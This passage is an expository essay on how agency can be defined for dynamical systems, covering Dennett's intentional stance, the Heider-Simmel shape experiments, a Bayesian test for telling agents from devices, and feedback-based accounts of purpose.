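# Defining agency in dynamical systems: the objection that it is projection and the objection that it is everywhere

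## What agency means and the two objections to defining it

Agency is the capacity of a system to act toward goals of its own. A white blood cell chasing a bacterium seems to have this capacity, and a hurricane crossing the sea seems to lack it. *Is Life Just Different?*, a 2026 Quanta Magazine essay on the idea that all living things are agents, uses both examples. According to the essay, nobody can watch the cell without supposing that it is trying to accomplish something, whereas hurricanes "just are". Philosophers, biologists and engineers have tried to turn that impression into a definition, but they have not agreed on what agency requires or how far beyond human beings it extends.

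It is hard to name a difference between the two systems that justifies describing them so differently. Both are complex, and both keep a recognisable form while matter and energy pass through them. A more promising difference may be that the cell changes course when the bacterium does, while the storm goes where the surrounding winds push it. A cell whose prey escapes also seems to have failed at something, while a hurricane that dies out over cold water does not. A sceptic can reply that the cell turns because molecules given off by the bacterium bind to the cell's surface, which is as physical a process as being pushed by wind, and that the "failure" may exist only for an onlooker who expected a capture.

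One objection to defining agency, the deflationary objection, is that calling a system an agent reflects the observer's habits or convenience rather than a distinct property of the system. The other, the inflationary objection, is that a definition that doesn't depend on human psychology would include almost every complex system, so it wouldn't distinguish agents from other systems.

### States, goals and standards

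A dynamical system is a set of possible states together with a rule for how the state changes over time. For a cooling cup of tea, the state is the temperature T, and the rule is Newton's law of cooling, dT/dt = −k(T − R), where R is the temperature of the room and k is a positive number that depends on the cup. Tea hotter than the room cools, tea colder than the room warms, and tea at temperature R stays there. R is therefore an attractor, meaning a state or set of states toward which a system settles. An attractor's basin of attraction is the set of starting states from which the system settles toward it. For the tea, every starting temperature lies in the same basin. A light switch has two attractors, on and off, and the halfway point of the lever separates their basins because a spring pushes the lever away from that point toward whichever end is closer.

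Cells and hurricanes are dynamical systems too, with vastly more variables, so the vocabulary so far favours neither side.

Goal-directedness is the tendency of a system to reach or keep some state across disturbances and different starting points. A dog heading for its food bowl meets this definition, because it can set out from any room and will go round by the hall if someone has shut the kitchen door. A cup of tea also meets it, because the tea ends at room temperature from any starting temperature, even if someone drops in an ice cube. A definition that includes the dog but excludes the tea needs a further condition.

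One candidate is normativity, which means that a system has its own standard by which its activity can succeed or fail. A fish that bites an angler's lure has made a mistake by a standard related to its own need for food. A corkscrew that crumbles the cork has also gone wrong, but by the standard of the person who wants the wine. Tea that is still warm after an hour has not gone wrong by any standard of its own. Most people find these cases easy to judge, but it is much harder to say what in the fish makes the standard its own.

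### Having a goal and behaving as if one had it

Biologists have long used the language of goals without committing themselves to it. *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization* (Bourrat and Barron, 2026) describes the usual distinction between teleology, actually having a goal, and teleonomy, acting as if one had it. Hearts are "for" pumping blood and bacteria "seek" nutrients in the second sense. The philosopher of biology Samir Okasha gives the example of a cactus, discussed in the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of his 2018 book *Agents and Goals in Evolution*. A biologist can treat the cactus as an agent with the goal of surviving across generations, and its spines as a strategy for keeping off animals that would eat it. This helps the biologist understand why cacti have spines without supposing that a cactus is trying to do anything.

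Some cases may not be like the cactus. According to the Quanta Magazine essay, a hare running from a fox is genuinely trying to escape and does not merely look that way. To evaluate that claim, we need to know what "genuinely" adds. The American philosopher Daniel Dennett made the best-known attempt to do without the word.

Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, distinguished three strategies, or stances, for predicting what a system will do. The physical stance is to predict from the system's material state and the laws of nature, as a cook does when predicting what will happen to a pot left on the burner. The design stance is to ignore the material and assume that the system will work as designed. Almost anyone can predict this way when an alarm clock will ring, without knowing whether it contains brass wheels or silicon chips, but the prediction fails if the clock malfunctions. The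 intentional stance is to treat the system as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, work out what it ought to believe given its situation and what it ought to want, and predict that it will do whatever best serves those wants.

Dennett's example was a chess-playing computer. In 1971, the best programs were already too complicated for their designers to predict by following the instructions. A human opponent could predict better by working out the best move, given the rules and the goal of checkmate, and expecting the program to make it. Design-stance predictions assume that nothing has broken down, and intentional-stance predictions like the opponent's also assume that the design is good.

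In 1971, Dennett held that a thing is an intentional system only in relation to the strategies of someone trying to predict it, and that adopting the intentional stance is a pragmatic decision. Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, went further, holding that any system whose behaviour the stance reliably predicts in many cases is a believer "in the fullest sense of the word". He declined to distinguish systems that really have beliefs from those that are merely convenient to treat as if they did, calling the task a Sisyphean labour.

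Dennett himself raised the objection that everything would then count as a rational agent. Even the lectern in his lecture room could count as one that believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there, since these attributions correctly predict that it will stay put. He replied that the intentional stance adds no predictive power in this case, because everyone already knew that the lectern would do nothing and had chosen the beliefs and desires to fit. With people, animals and chess computers, the stance yields predictions that we could not practically get by any other method.

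Whether physical prediction is out of reach depends on who is predicting. Robert Nozick, another American philosopher, had suggested imagining Martians so good at physics that they could predict every human movement from the motions of particles. They would not need the intentional stance to predict people, just as an engineer does not need it to predict a thermostat, so human agency would seem to depend on the observer. Dennett answered that such Martians could foresee the exact finger movements by which a stockbroker orders 500 shares of General Motors, but would miss a real, objective pattern unless they also saw that countless other movements, by countless other people, would have had the same effect on the market. On this view, whether the stance succeeds does not depend on observers, even though they are free to adopt it or not.

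That is a good reply to the charge that agency is pure invention, but it leaves the boundary vague because the strategy works "at least a little bit" on many things. Dennett's examples include clams, lightning, and apple trees described as cautious about concluding that spring has come.

### From minimal agents to human ones

Part of the disagreement arises because people use "agency" for several capacities. Philosophers usually model it on human intentional action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* traces what it calls the standard conception to Elizabeth Anscombe and Donald Davidson, for whom acting intentionally means acting for a reason. On the causal theory that grew out of Davidson's work, a movement counts as an intentional action if the right desires, beliefs or intentions cause it in the right way. This model is demanding, and Pacherie (2026) points out in *Agency*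 that philosophers who start from intentional action find it hard to give any positive account of simpler kinds.

Okasha lays out four concepts of an agent, from minimal to maximal. A minimal agent does things, as opposed to having things happen to it. The philosopher Fred Dretske illustrated the difference by contrasting a rat that moves its paw toward a lever with a scientist who takes hold of the paw and moves it. The movement counts as something the rat does if its immediate cause is inside the rat. Dividing cells, beating hearts and many machines pass this test. A species does not, because extinction happens to it when its members die.

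The next concept comes from artificial intelligence, where an intelligent agent is anything that senses its surroundings and changes its behaviour in response. White blood cells and thermostats both qualify. Economists use a third concept, on which an agent is rational if its choices are consistent. For instance, if it picks A over B and B over C, it must also pick A over C. An agent whose choices are consistent enough behaves as if it were maximising some quantity, and economists make no claim about what goes on in its head. A butterfly choosing a plant to lay eggs on could qualify. The most demanding concept is the intentional agent, whose beliefs, desires and intentions cause what it does. A bacterium swimming toward oxygen does not qualify, because the right explanation of its movement does not mention what it believes.

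Okasha doubts that any of the four concepts captures what people mean when they single out organisms as agents. Organs and cells within an organism also respond flexibly to their surroundings, and the whole organism seems special in having a kind of autonomy that none of these concepts includes.

The range makes it easier to distinguish agency from cognition and consciousness. Cognition is acquiring and processing information, as in perceiving, remembering and inferring. Consciousness is having any experience at all. Either may turn out to accompany agency, or to be necessary for some forms of it, but this would have to be discovered or argued for, because the idea of acting toward one's own goals does not include it. Some disputes shrink once the speakers say which concept they mean. James DiFrisco, a philosopher and theoretical biologist, told Quanta Magazine that the word gets its meaning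 from human talk of intentions, deliberation and personhood. The biologist Sonia Sultan, who defends the agency of organisms, told the magazine that she is not implying conscious desire or intentionality. They disagree partly because they use the word differently. Both objections remain after this clarification, because they apply to any concept of agency that extends beyond the human case.

### The deflationary objection

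Deflationists can put their case as follows.

1. People readily attribute goals even to things that have none, so the impression that a system has a goal is weak evidence that it does.
2. Behaviour that fits one goal fits many others equally well, so behaviour does not settle which goal a system has, or whether it has any.
3. An account of the system's mechanism, together with the history that produced it, already explains everything the system does.
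4. If impressions do not reveal a property, behaviour does not settle it and explanation does not need it, there is no reason to think that the system has it.
5. Therefore agency talk reports the observer's habits or convenience and no distinct property of the system.

The easiest premise to support is that people over-attribute agency. An electrician once explained to Dennett that lightning always wants to find the best way to ground but sometimes gets tricked into taking second-best paths. The explanation was useful for protecting a water pump, even though lightning doesn't want anything. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) treats chatbots as a clear case in which people can attribute intentions because of their own dispositions, whatever the system's capacities. This habit may be basic to how people think. Sims (2019), as described in the Stanford Encyclopedia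 of Philosophy's *Notes to Agency*, derives the adult concept of an agent from a "minimal mindreading mechanism" that disposes people to treat agents as distinct from other things.

By itself, this shows only that the detector gives false alarms. Agency could still exist even if the detector is a poor guide to it, so deflationists need the other premises as well.

The underdetermination of goals means that the same behaviour fits many different goals equally well. A cheetah running down a gazelle could equally be said to be trying to catch prey or to produce offspring. Bourrat and Barron use this case to show that goals are relative to a time horizon, and they avoid the problem by considering only survival and reproduction. The problem is sharper for the white blood cell, which could be pursuing either the bacterium or a higher concentration of the chemicals that the bacterium gives off.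 Experiments shorten the list of possible goals without reducing it to one. For example, an experimenter could release the chemicals from a pipette with no bacterium nearby. If the cell heads for the pipette, its goal could still be the chemicals, the state of its own receptors, or bacteria, if it has mistaken the pipette for one.

Dennett thought that a richer system would narrow the list of possible readings further. The control mechanism of a simple thermostat could just as well regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train, so nothing in the device makes its states concern heat. If it had more ways of sensing the room and acting on it, fewer alternative readings would fit. Eventually a single reading would be "practically (but never in principle)" forced on the interpreter. Dennett's concession that other readings remain possible in principle is enough for a deflationist's case.

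The same problem affects whether a system is an agent at all, not just which goals it has. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) argues that the answer depends on prior choices, including where one draws the boundary between the system and its environment and which variables one puts into a causal model of it. An agent can appear in the model under one plausible choice of variables and disappear under another. Agency could still be real, just as velocity is real even though it depends on a frame of reference. But the comparison helps only if there are rules for translating between frames, as there are for velocity, or reasons in the system for preferring one frame to another. If the choice is arbitrary, as the paper claims, the deflationist's case is considerably stronger.

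In *Biological agency*, a 2025 critique, DiFrisco and his colleague Richard Gawne reject the claim that the agency of organisms escapes explanation by physiological and developmental mechanisms or by natural selection. They find it theoretically unsound and unsupported by current biology. A defender of agency can accept this and still deny that mechanism explains everything worth explaining. *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* gives an argument of this kind. An animal seeks food in many different ways, in response to many different sensory inputs, and it is not credible that physiology will find anything common to all these episodes that it does not also find in other behaviour. In each episode, though, the animal wants food and does what it thinks will provide it, so describing behaviour by its goals can group episodes that physiology would not. This does not settle whether the grouping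 belongs to the animal or to the person who finds it useful, and the argument itself appeals to what "answers to our interests".

### The inflationary objection

The inflationary objection begins from a reasonable wish to avoid all this by leaving human psychology out.

1. A definition of agency that is to cover cells, machines and unfamiliar creatures cannot require beliefs, deliberation or the ability to report one's reasons.
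2. Without these, the definition has to rest on neutral features such as internal causes, stable end states, persistence or responsiveness to surroundings.
3. Almost every complex system has whatever neutral features the definition names.
4. A term that applies to almost every complex system marks out nothing.
5. Therefore a definition of agency free of human psychology marks out nothing.

The conclusion plainly holds for at least one sense of the word. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that things in causal relations act on one another, and that in this very broad sense agency is "virtually everywhere". Goal-directedness is also virtually everywhere if it only means reaching the same end from different starting points, as in the example of the cup of tea.

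The objection that agency is everywhere depends mainly on the premise that almost every complex system will meet any neutral criterion. No list of examples can prove this premise, because it covers every definition that anyone might propose. Critics can only test proposals one at a time, by looking for a flame or a pendulum that meets the criterion. To refute the premise, a defender needs just one criterion that includes the white blood cell and excludes the hurricane for some reason other than the wish to get that result.

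One can also reply that a notion can apply to almost everything and still distinguish things by degree. All ordinary objects have mass, and mass is a useful notion because they have different amounts of it. The neuroscientist Kevin Mitchell, who thinks that all living organisms act for reasons of their own, told Quanta Magazine that he does not regard agency as all-or-none. Under a graded definition, a hurricane could have a little agency without that counting against the definition. Its proponents would still need to explain why a cell has more, and on a scale of size, energy or persistence the hurricane might well rank higher.

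### Why answering one objection feeds the other

To refute the deflationist, we need a property that exists independently of observers, preferably one that an instrument could measure. A more neutral property makes a better refutation, but storms and flames are also more likely to have it. We can add conditions to exclude them, but if those conditions come from the human case, or from what observers find it useful to say, the deflationist can reply that the definition now describes the observers. Dennett's treatment of the lectern is open to this complaint, since he excludes the lectern because taking the intentional stance toward it gives us no predictive power that we lacked before.

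Looking inside the system may not solve the problem. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) criticises definitions based on outward behaviour as circular, because they make behaviour the mark of agency and so count a good mimic as an agent. It proposes defining agency from the bottom up, by the mechanisms that produce the behaviour. This would expose some mimics, but somebody has to decide which mechanisms are relevant. If that choice rests on which systems already strike people as agents, the deflationist can ask the same question again.

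The philosopher Fermín Fulda found the same dilemma in research on bacteria. In *Natural Agency* (2017), he argued that researchers who assume agency requires cognition have only two options when a bacterium swims up a nutrient gradient. They can call it an automaton whose apparent purposiveness is an illusion, or they can credit it with full-blown cognition, which goes beyond the evidence. Reasons for rejecting either option look like reasons for accepting the other. Fulda instead rejected the assumption and allowed that a bacterium can pursue goals without cognition. But if agency doesn't require cognition, a definition needs some other way to exclude hurricanes and so answer the inflationary objection.

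In a 2020 essay, Dennett and the biologist Michael Levin warned against "teleophobia", an irrational fear of goal-directed language. Bourrat and Barron partly agree, but argue that "teleophilia", attributing goals indiscriminately, is at least as counterproductive. They want a definition that counts some non-human systems as agents and excludes others, for reasons found in the systems themselves. Their test is whether a thing can maintain itself and reproduce in its normal surroundings. Passing it makes something only a candidate for having goals. They deliberately limit the test to biology, so it can be used to assess a white blood cell but not a hurricane.

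## Moving shapes on a screen: telling agents from mechanisms by behaviour

The deflationary objection starts from the premise that people attribute goals to things that have none. The best-known evidence for this comes from a film that the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel made for *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior* (1944). For about two and a half minutes, a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc move in and around a rectangle, part of which opens and closes like a door. Heider and Simmel cut the shapes out of cardboard, laid them on a glass plate and moved them a little between exposures.

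Heider and Simmel showed the film twice to 34 undergraduate women and asked them to write down what happened. Thirty-three described the shapes as living beings, mostly people and in two cases birds, and 19 told a connected story. In a typical story, a man has planned to meet a girl, but she arrives with another man. The two men fight, and the first then chases the girl around a room until the second gets the door open. The other viewer kept almost entirely to geometry, though she called the large triangle "he" at the end.

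A second group of 36 was told to interpret the movements as the actions of persons. They agreed closely about what sort of persons these were, and 35 called the large triangle aggressive, mean, a bully or something similar. Because they had been told to see persons, only the first group can show that people see living beings without prompting. *Attributing Social Meaning to Animated Shapes* returned to the question 75 years later with 32 new films and 66 viewers, because many researchers were still relying on the original film.

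A third group of 44 watched the film backwards, and their stories varied much more. In one scene of the reversed film, the small triangle and the disc move around the house behind the large triangle. Nine viewers clearly described one side as the cause of this movement. Four of them saw the pair chasing the large triangle, and five saw the large triangle leading the pair, in one case as a businessman showing them a house he hoped to sell. Each reading fitted the character that the viewer had already given the large triangle. The same movement supported opposite accounts of who wanted what, so it underdetermined the shapes' goals.

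The viewers' descriptions of the film are less clearly mistaken than they may seem. Heider and Simmel had staged a fight and a chase, so viewers who reported them correctly recognised what the film depicted. A viewer can also write that "the girl gets worried" without believing that a cardboard disc has worries, just as people can describe the plot of a cartoon without believing that the drawings have feelings. The experiment does show that movement alone, without faces or bodies, is enough to make people describe things in terms of goals.

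### Which movements look alive

Later experimenters reduced the display to a single moving shape to find out which features matter. *When shapes are more than shapes* (Torabian and Grossman, 2023) reviews this work. A shape tends to look alive if it starts moving, changes speed or turns without anything touching it. If it keeps a steady course, or turns because something has hit it, the impression usually disappears. A short line that rotates to point along its new path looks more alive than one that changes course without rotating. The common element seems to be that the object behaves as if it had its own source of energy.

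Tremoulet and Feldman (2006), in *The influence of spatial context and the role of intentionality*, found that a shape's surroundings can strengthen or suppress the impression that it is alive, and that it looks alive to the extent that viewers also attribute intentions to it. Gravity is part of the surroundings. *Understanding biological motion through the lens of animate motion processing* (Shen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which more people judged a dot alive when it moved up an upright screen than when it moved down. The difference disappeared when the experimenters laid the screen flat, so that neither direction went against gravity.

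Some of this sensitivity needs little or no learning. Shen and colleagues report that human newborns prefer to look at objects that set themselves in motion. They also report that newly hatched chicks with no visual experience prefer shapes that change speed, and that the chicks approach shapes that move against gravity. These findings suggest that the impression of life comes from a quick response to a few cues, which fits the deflationist's view. But such a response could have evolved because the cues usually do come from animals.

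People can see a chase where there is certainly none, as in an experiment the philosopher Mason Westfall describes in *Perceiving Agency*. Brian Scholl, Tao Gao and a colleague had people steer a cursor around a screen full of chevrons that moved at random. The chevrons seemed to hunt the cursor like a pack of wolves when they kept pointing at it, but not when they pointed at right angles to it. In one version, participants also had to escape a red cursor that really was chasing them, and they did worst when the chevrons pointed at their own cursor. The chevrons moved just as randomly in every condition. Nobody staged this chase, unlike the fight in the 1944 film, and Westfall reports that it still looks like a chase when he tries to see it otherwise.

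### An over-sensitive detector

A popular evolutionary explanation is that people have a "hyperactive agency detection device", a mental mechanism that errs on the side of seeing agents. *Religion and Morality* explains the reasoning: for our ancestors, mistaking a predator for a rustling tree was worse than mistaking a rustling tree for a predator, so natural selection should have favoured the less harmful error. Suppose being caught by a lion is 99 times as bad as running away for nothing. Then running is the better policy whenever the chance of a lion is above 1 in 100, even though most of the alarms will be false. But this argument only supports running, and a creature could run at a 1 in 100 chance without seeing a lion or believing that there is one.

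To show that people are biased toward seeing agents that aren't there, an experimenter must compare how often they see an agent that is absent with how often they miss one that is present. Supporters of the claim regard the experimental evidence as strong, and *The Representation of Agents in Auditory Verbal Hallucinations* cites Heider and Simmel's film as showing a bias toward agency when what people perceive is ambiguous. But the film shows shapes in plain view with many cues of life, and it has no agents for a viewer to miss. *The Double-Edged Sword of Anthropomorphism in LLMs* mentions a closer test, in which people told that an image might contain letters or faces reported seeing them in pure noise more than a third of the time. Letters aren't agents, though, so this result may reflect suggestion more than a special detector for agents.

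In *I see moving people*, Szymanek, Senderecka and Hohol (2026) showed 74 people short animations of white dots. In half of them, 12 dots traced the movements of a walking person, and in the other half the same dots were scattered across the display. The researchers hid both kinds among 24, 48, 96 or 192 other moving dots and asked whether a walker was present. They told one group that 75% of the animations contained a walker and the other group that 25% did.

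People said "yes" less readily as the display became noisier, which is the opposite of what we should expect if ambiguity triggers the detector. They missed walkers rather than reporting ones that weren't there. People who had been told to expect many walkers were also more inclined to report one, and the gap between the groups was widest at the highest level of noise. Szymanek and colleagues take this to support a rival theory, on which people see agents that aren't there when they expect agents and their senses are unreliable. But they acknowledge that, at the highest level of noise, some participants may simply have relied on the percentage they had been given.

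A defender of the detector could add that missing a walker on a monitor is harmless, whereas the lion argument depends on a miss being dangerous. This reply would support a detector that becomes more sensitive in danger, but not the version that Szymanek and colleagues say their results challenge, which produces false alarms whenever the evidence is ambiguous.

Even a detector with a bias toward false alarms could be right much of the time. Han, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying critical kinematic features of animate motion and contribution to animacy perception*, found that people can tell flying birds from drones by their motion alone. Birds accelerate and turn more sharply, and their paths fluctuate more. People appear to decide by spotting a key feature rather than by adding up evidence, which helps explain how a few well-chosen movements can fool them. The detector is also selective.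 Westfall points out that a plastic bag tossed about by the wind usually doesn't look alive, even though it moves unpredictably, and a model train doesn't either. Most plants don't look alive either, so people aren't simply detecting life.

In *When AI ethicists shoot from the hip*, Bracanović (2026) uses the detector to explain why scholars attribute agency to AI systems. He says these systems are not agents in any meaningful sense because they lack intentions, emotions and desires. If he is right, an over-sensitive detector may explain the mistake. But the detector is not evidence that he is right, because people would have the same impression of a system that did have intentions. To find out whether the impression is wrong, as it is with the random chevrons, we have to examine the system, or at least its behaviour, by a method that doesn't rely on the impression.

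### Real patterns

Dennett thought that behaviour could provide such a method. He argued that the Martians would miss a real pattern if they saw only particles. This argument needs an account of what makes a pattern real, which he gave in his 1991 essay *Real Patterns*. A pattern is present in data if some description of the data is shorter than an item-by-item list, whether or not anyone has found that description. For example, "alternate, starting with 0" can replace a list of 1,000 digits that alternate between 0 and 1. If three of the digits are wrong, the instruction plus a note of the exceptions is still much shorter than the list, so a pattern can be real even if a few of the data points don't fit it.

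The intentional stance is justified in the same way. "She is going to the station" is a short description that covers a long series of steps, turns and pauses at kerbs, and predicts the next ones. An observer has to notice that the description fits, but doesn't make it fit. Dennett can therefore reply to the claim that agency is a projection by saying that some behaviour really is easier to describe by a goal and some isn't. The movement of the random chevrons isn't, since "they are chasing the cursor" gives wrong predictions about where they will go next.

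Dennett accepted that two people might find different patterns in the same behaviour, each tolerating different exceptions, with no deeper fact to decide between them. He also didn't formalise how to compare their descriptions. Using the comparison as a test requires a way to measure how well each description fits and how complex it is.

### Agents and devices

In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg (2018) supplied a measure. They consider two ways to describe a system that receives an input and produces an output at each time step. A *device* is described by a rule that gives the probability of each possible next output, based on the inputs and outputs so far. An *agent* is described by a function that it tries to maximise, such as a reward for reaching a certain place. To predict an agent, we work out which action would best serve that function in its surroundings and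 expect the agent to take that action most of the time.

A falling stone is better described as a device than as an agent. Newton's laws explain why it follows a parabola, and saying that it wants to reach the ground doesn't. The network that proposed moves in AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, is better described as an agent. It could play at a high level by reacting to the position on the board, without searching ahead. A mechanical description of the network would be a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, while "it wants to win at Go" is very short.

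The comparison uses Bayes' rule, which says how to revise the probability of a hypothesis in the light of evidence. Let D be the probability of the observed behaviour averaged over all the devices under consideration, giving each device a weight, or prior, that reflects how plausible it was beforehand. Let G be the corresponding average over all the possible goals. If "agent" and "device" start out equally likely, then

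P(agent | behaviour) = G / (G + D).

The averaging makes the test fair. Among a vast number of devices, one will always fit the behaviour perfectly, but it gets only a tiny share of the total weight. A family of hypotheses does well if a reasonable share of its members would have led us to expect what happened.

Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle moving through a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Treated as an agent, the triangle could have any of four goals, one for each balloon. Treated as a device, it could respond only to its last move and the contents of the square ahead, which still allows more than 100 trillion rules.

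When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the odds favoured the device description by over 200 million to 1. When it took the fastest route to the magenta balloon, the odds favoured the agent description by about 940 to 1. They also favoured the agent description, by nearly 100,000 to 1, when the triangle took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, which it could have reached in 36. That balloon was hard to reach, and a triangle following a reactive rule would have had trouble getting there at all. A triangle that turned whenever it met a wall was classified as a device, although an onlooker might say that it wanted to avoid walls. Both descriptions fitted random movement badly, but the odds favoured the device description by about 12 to 1.

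In another run, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned back for a different one. When an agent was defined as having a fixed goal for the whole journey, the path strongly favoured the device description. When the researchers changed only that definition, allowing an agent to change its goal occasionally, the same path favoured the agent description by hundreds of trillions to 1.

These results show that the method can separate kinds of behaviour that people would also separate, though Orseau and colleagues did not compare its classifications with human judgements. The results are also awkward for anyone who wants a definition of agency, because the experimenter chose the moves of the triangle that scored 940 to 1 as an agent. The triangle was a puppet, much like the cardboard ones of 1944, and any goal belonged to the person moving it. The test detects behaviour that a goal describes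 well, but it does not show whose goal it is or whether anything has it.

### A toy example

In a made-up example, a system makes ten moves on a grid, each up, down, left or right. A device follows one of four rules: always go up, always go down, always go left or always go right. An agent heads for one of 25 goals, and at every step exactly one move is best for each goal. Whether the system is a device or an agent, it makes the move that follows its rule or is best for its goal with probability 0.9, and each of the other three moves with probability 1/30. Device and agent are equally likely beforehand, with a prior of 1/4 for each rule among devices and 1/25 for each goal among agents.

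Suppose the system moves right ten times and arrives at a goal. "Always go right" and "head for that goal" both predict every move. The other rules and goals fit so badly that we can ignore them.

- Device: 1/4 × 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.087
- Agent: 1/25 × 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.014

The two descriptions fit equally well, so the factor 0.9¹⁰ cancels and leaves 25/4. The odds are 6.25 to 1 in favour of the device, only because there were fewer rules than goals to choose from.

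Now suppose a wall stands between the system and a goal six squares to the right. The system goes up two squares, right six and down two. The goal again predicts all ten moves, but the rule "always go right" predicts only six.

- Device: 1/4 × 0.9⁶ × (1/30)⁴ ≈ 0.00000016
- Agent: 1/25 × 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.014

Each of the four moves in the detour is 27 times as probable for the agent as for the device (0.9 divided by 1/30). Multiplying 27⁴ by the 4/25 from the priors gives odds of about 85,000 to 1 in favour of the agent.

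This fits the common view that going round an obstacle is a sign of having a goal. The result also depends heavily on the list of candidates. In the toy case, the direct route favours the device because there are only four rules and 25 goals. In Orseau and colleagues' grid, the fastest route to a balloon favoured the agent because there were only four goals and trillions of rules.

### A device with the detour built in

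The deflationist can answer by adding another candidate, a device that carries out a fixed list of moves: up, up, right six times, down, down. This candidate predicts the detour exactly as well as the goal does, so the odds between them depend entirely on the priors. If we count all 4¹⁰ (1,048,576) possible lists of ten moves as equally likely, the odds favour the agent over this particular list by about 42,000 to 1. If we give the list the same prior as the goal, the odds are even. Someone who knew that a factory made machines with just this route might give the list a prior of 1/4, and the odds would again be 6.25 to 1 in favour of the device.

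One can try to tell agents from mechanisms more reliably by changing the situation. Infants seem to reason this way about shapes. In experiments by György Gergely and colleagues, which Torabian and Grossman describe, infants watched one shape go around a barrier to reach another, then saw what it did once the barrier was gone. Infants expect an actor to take the most efficient path available, which is now the straight one. A machine with a fixed list of moves would repeat the detour, so removing the barrier distinguishes it from an agent.

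But it doesn't distinguish an agent from a device that follows the rule "go right, and step around anything in the way". Moving the goal to another square would expose that device, but the deflationist could then propose one that also responds to where the goal is. Each new test eliminates some devices and leaves more complicated ones that fit everything seen so far. Explanations in terms of goals are similarly flexible, since for any behaviour one can invent a goal that makes it optimal. The defender of agency has to say that the complicated devices and the contrived goals are less plausible because they are less simple.

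Orseau and colleagues considered a general way of doing this, which is to write each device as a computer program and give it a prior of 2^(−ℓ), where ℓ is the program's length in bits. A program ten bits longer then starts with about a thousandth of the weight, so a long list of moves is penalised heavily. But a single program, which they call an interpreter, can compute the best moves for reaching any goal it is given. The interpreter together with a goal is itself a device, and it behaves exactly like the agent with that goal. Describing an agent as a device therefore never takes more extra bits than the length of the interpreter. If the interpreter took 20 bits (a real one would need far more), the odds in favour of the agent could never exceed 2²⁰, or about a million to 1, however many detours the system made.

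Orseau and colleagues propose penalising devices for computing time as well as length, so that a device that has to plan its moves gets a lower prior. Agents are not penalised for planning, and the researchers noticed that almost everything might then look like an agent. To compensate, they suggest penalising agents in another way, for example by lowering a goal's prior from 2^(−ℓ) to 2^(−2ℓ). They could not determine from the triangle's movements whether that penalty is the right size. Two observers who choose different penalties for agents can watch the same detour, calculate correctly and still disagree about whether they have seen an agent.

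## The thermostat and the steam-engine governor: feedback as a mark of agency

If we can examine how a system produces a detour, we need not rely on simplicity to decide whether the detour shows a goal. We can look, for example, for negative feedback, in which a system responds to a deviation by reducing it. Animals and household thermostats both use negative feedback, so it could support a definition of agency that doesn't mention human psychology.

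Suppose someone sets a simple thermostat to 20 °C. It measures the room's temperature, switches the heater on when the temperature falls to 19 °C and off when it reaches 21 °C, and leaves the heater as it is in between. On a cold day the room cycles between these two temperatures. This is feedback because the heater changes the temperature that the thermostat measures next. It is negative feedback because the response opposes the deviation from 20 °C. In positive feedback the response adds to the deviation, as when a microphone picks up its own loudspeaker and the sound builds to a howl.

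A cup of tea ends up at the temperature of its surroundings, but a thermostat can keep a room near a set temperature when the temperature outside changes. A heater that always runs at the same power might keep a room 15 degrees warmer than the air outside. The room would be at 20 °C when it is 5 °C outside, but at only 10 °C when it is −5 °C outside. With a thermostat, and a heater that can keep the room up to 30 degrees warmer than outside, the room stays between 19 and 21 °C in both cases.

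### Purpose as the correction of error

In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow made feedback central to the study of purpose. They called behaviour purposeful if we can interpret it as directed to a goal, meaning a final condition in which the object stands in a definite relation to some other object or event. They reserved "teleological" for purposeful behaviour controlled by the remaining distance from the goal. A torpedo that steers by signals from its target behaves teleologically. A clock doesn't, because its movement, though orderly, is not directed to a final condition. A snake's strike at a frog is purposeful but not teleological in this sense, because it is too fast for the snake to correct by sight once it has begun.

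This appealed partly because it removed an old objection to teleology, that explaining behaviour by a goal seems to make a future event cause a present one. The torpedo's present error, the angle between its course and its target, is enough to turn the rudder, whether or not the torpedo ever hits anything.

The proposal also led to a hypothesis about the brain. A machine that follows a moving light will swing from side to side in growing arcs if it overshoots and then overcorrects. Rosenblueth and colleagues noticed a very similar pattern in patients with damage to the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain. When these patients lift a glass of water, the hand swings more and more widely as the glass nears the mouth. The researchers proposed that the cerebellum's main function is to control feedback in purposeful movement. Physiologists could find this hypothesis false, so treating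 the movement as error correction is more than a description of how it looks to an onlooker.

Even so, a deflationist can object to the word "interpret" in the definition. Rosenblueth and colleagues admitted that it was vague, and replied that the purpose of a voluntary act is a physiological fact. Someone who decides to drink from a glass selects that purpose, and the muscles follow without separate commands. This answer is reasonable for people, but it doesn't show that a torpedo's purpose is a fact, because torpedoes perform no voluntary acts.

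The definition is also open to the objection that it finds agency everywhere. By Newton's law of cooling, tea cools at a rate proportional to the difference between its present temperature and its final one. In that sense, the tea's distance from its final state controls how it changes. A defender can answer that a thermostat, unlike tea, has a separate part that senses the difference and switches a separate supply of energy, and that cutting the wire between them would let the room's temperature drift.

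Some feedback devices have no separate signal. In a toilet tank, rising water lifts a float, and the float shuts the valve. The philosophy blog post *Feedback Control without Information Processing* argues that nothing in this device should be called information processing, because the parts simply push on one another. If agency required a separate signal, a tank with an electronic sensor might qualify while a tank with a float did not, although both fill to the same line. It is hard to see why this difference in mechanism should decide which tank has a goal.

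### Three beliefs and a dial

In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979), the computer scientist John McCarthy argued that ascribing a belief to a machine is legitimate when it expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person, and useful when it helps us understand, predict or repair the machine. He ascribed three possible beliefs to a simple thermostat, that the room is too cold, too hot or OK, and one goal, that the room should be OK. He ascribed no beliefs to it about the weather, or even about whether the heat is on.

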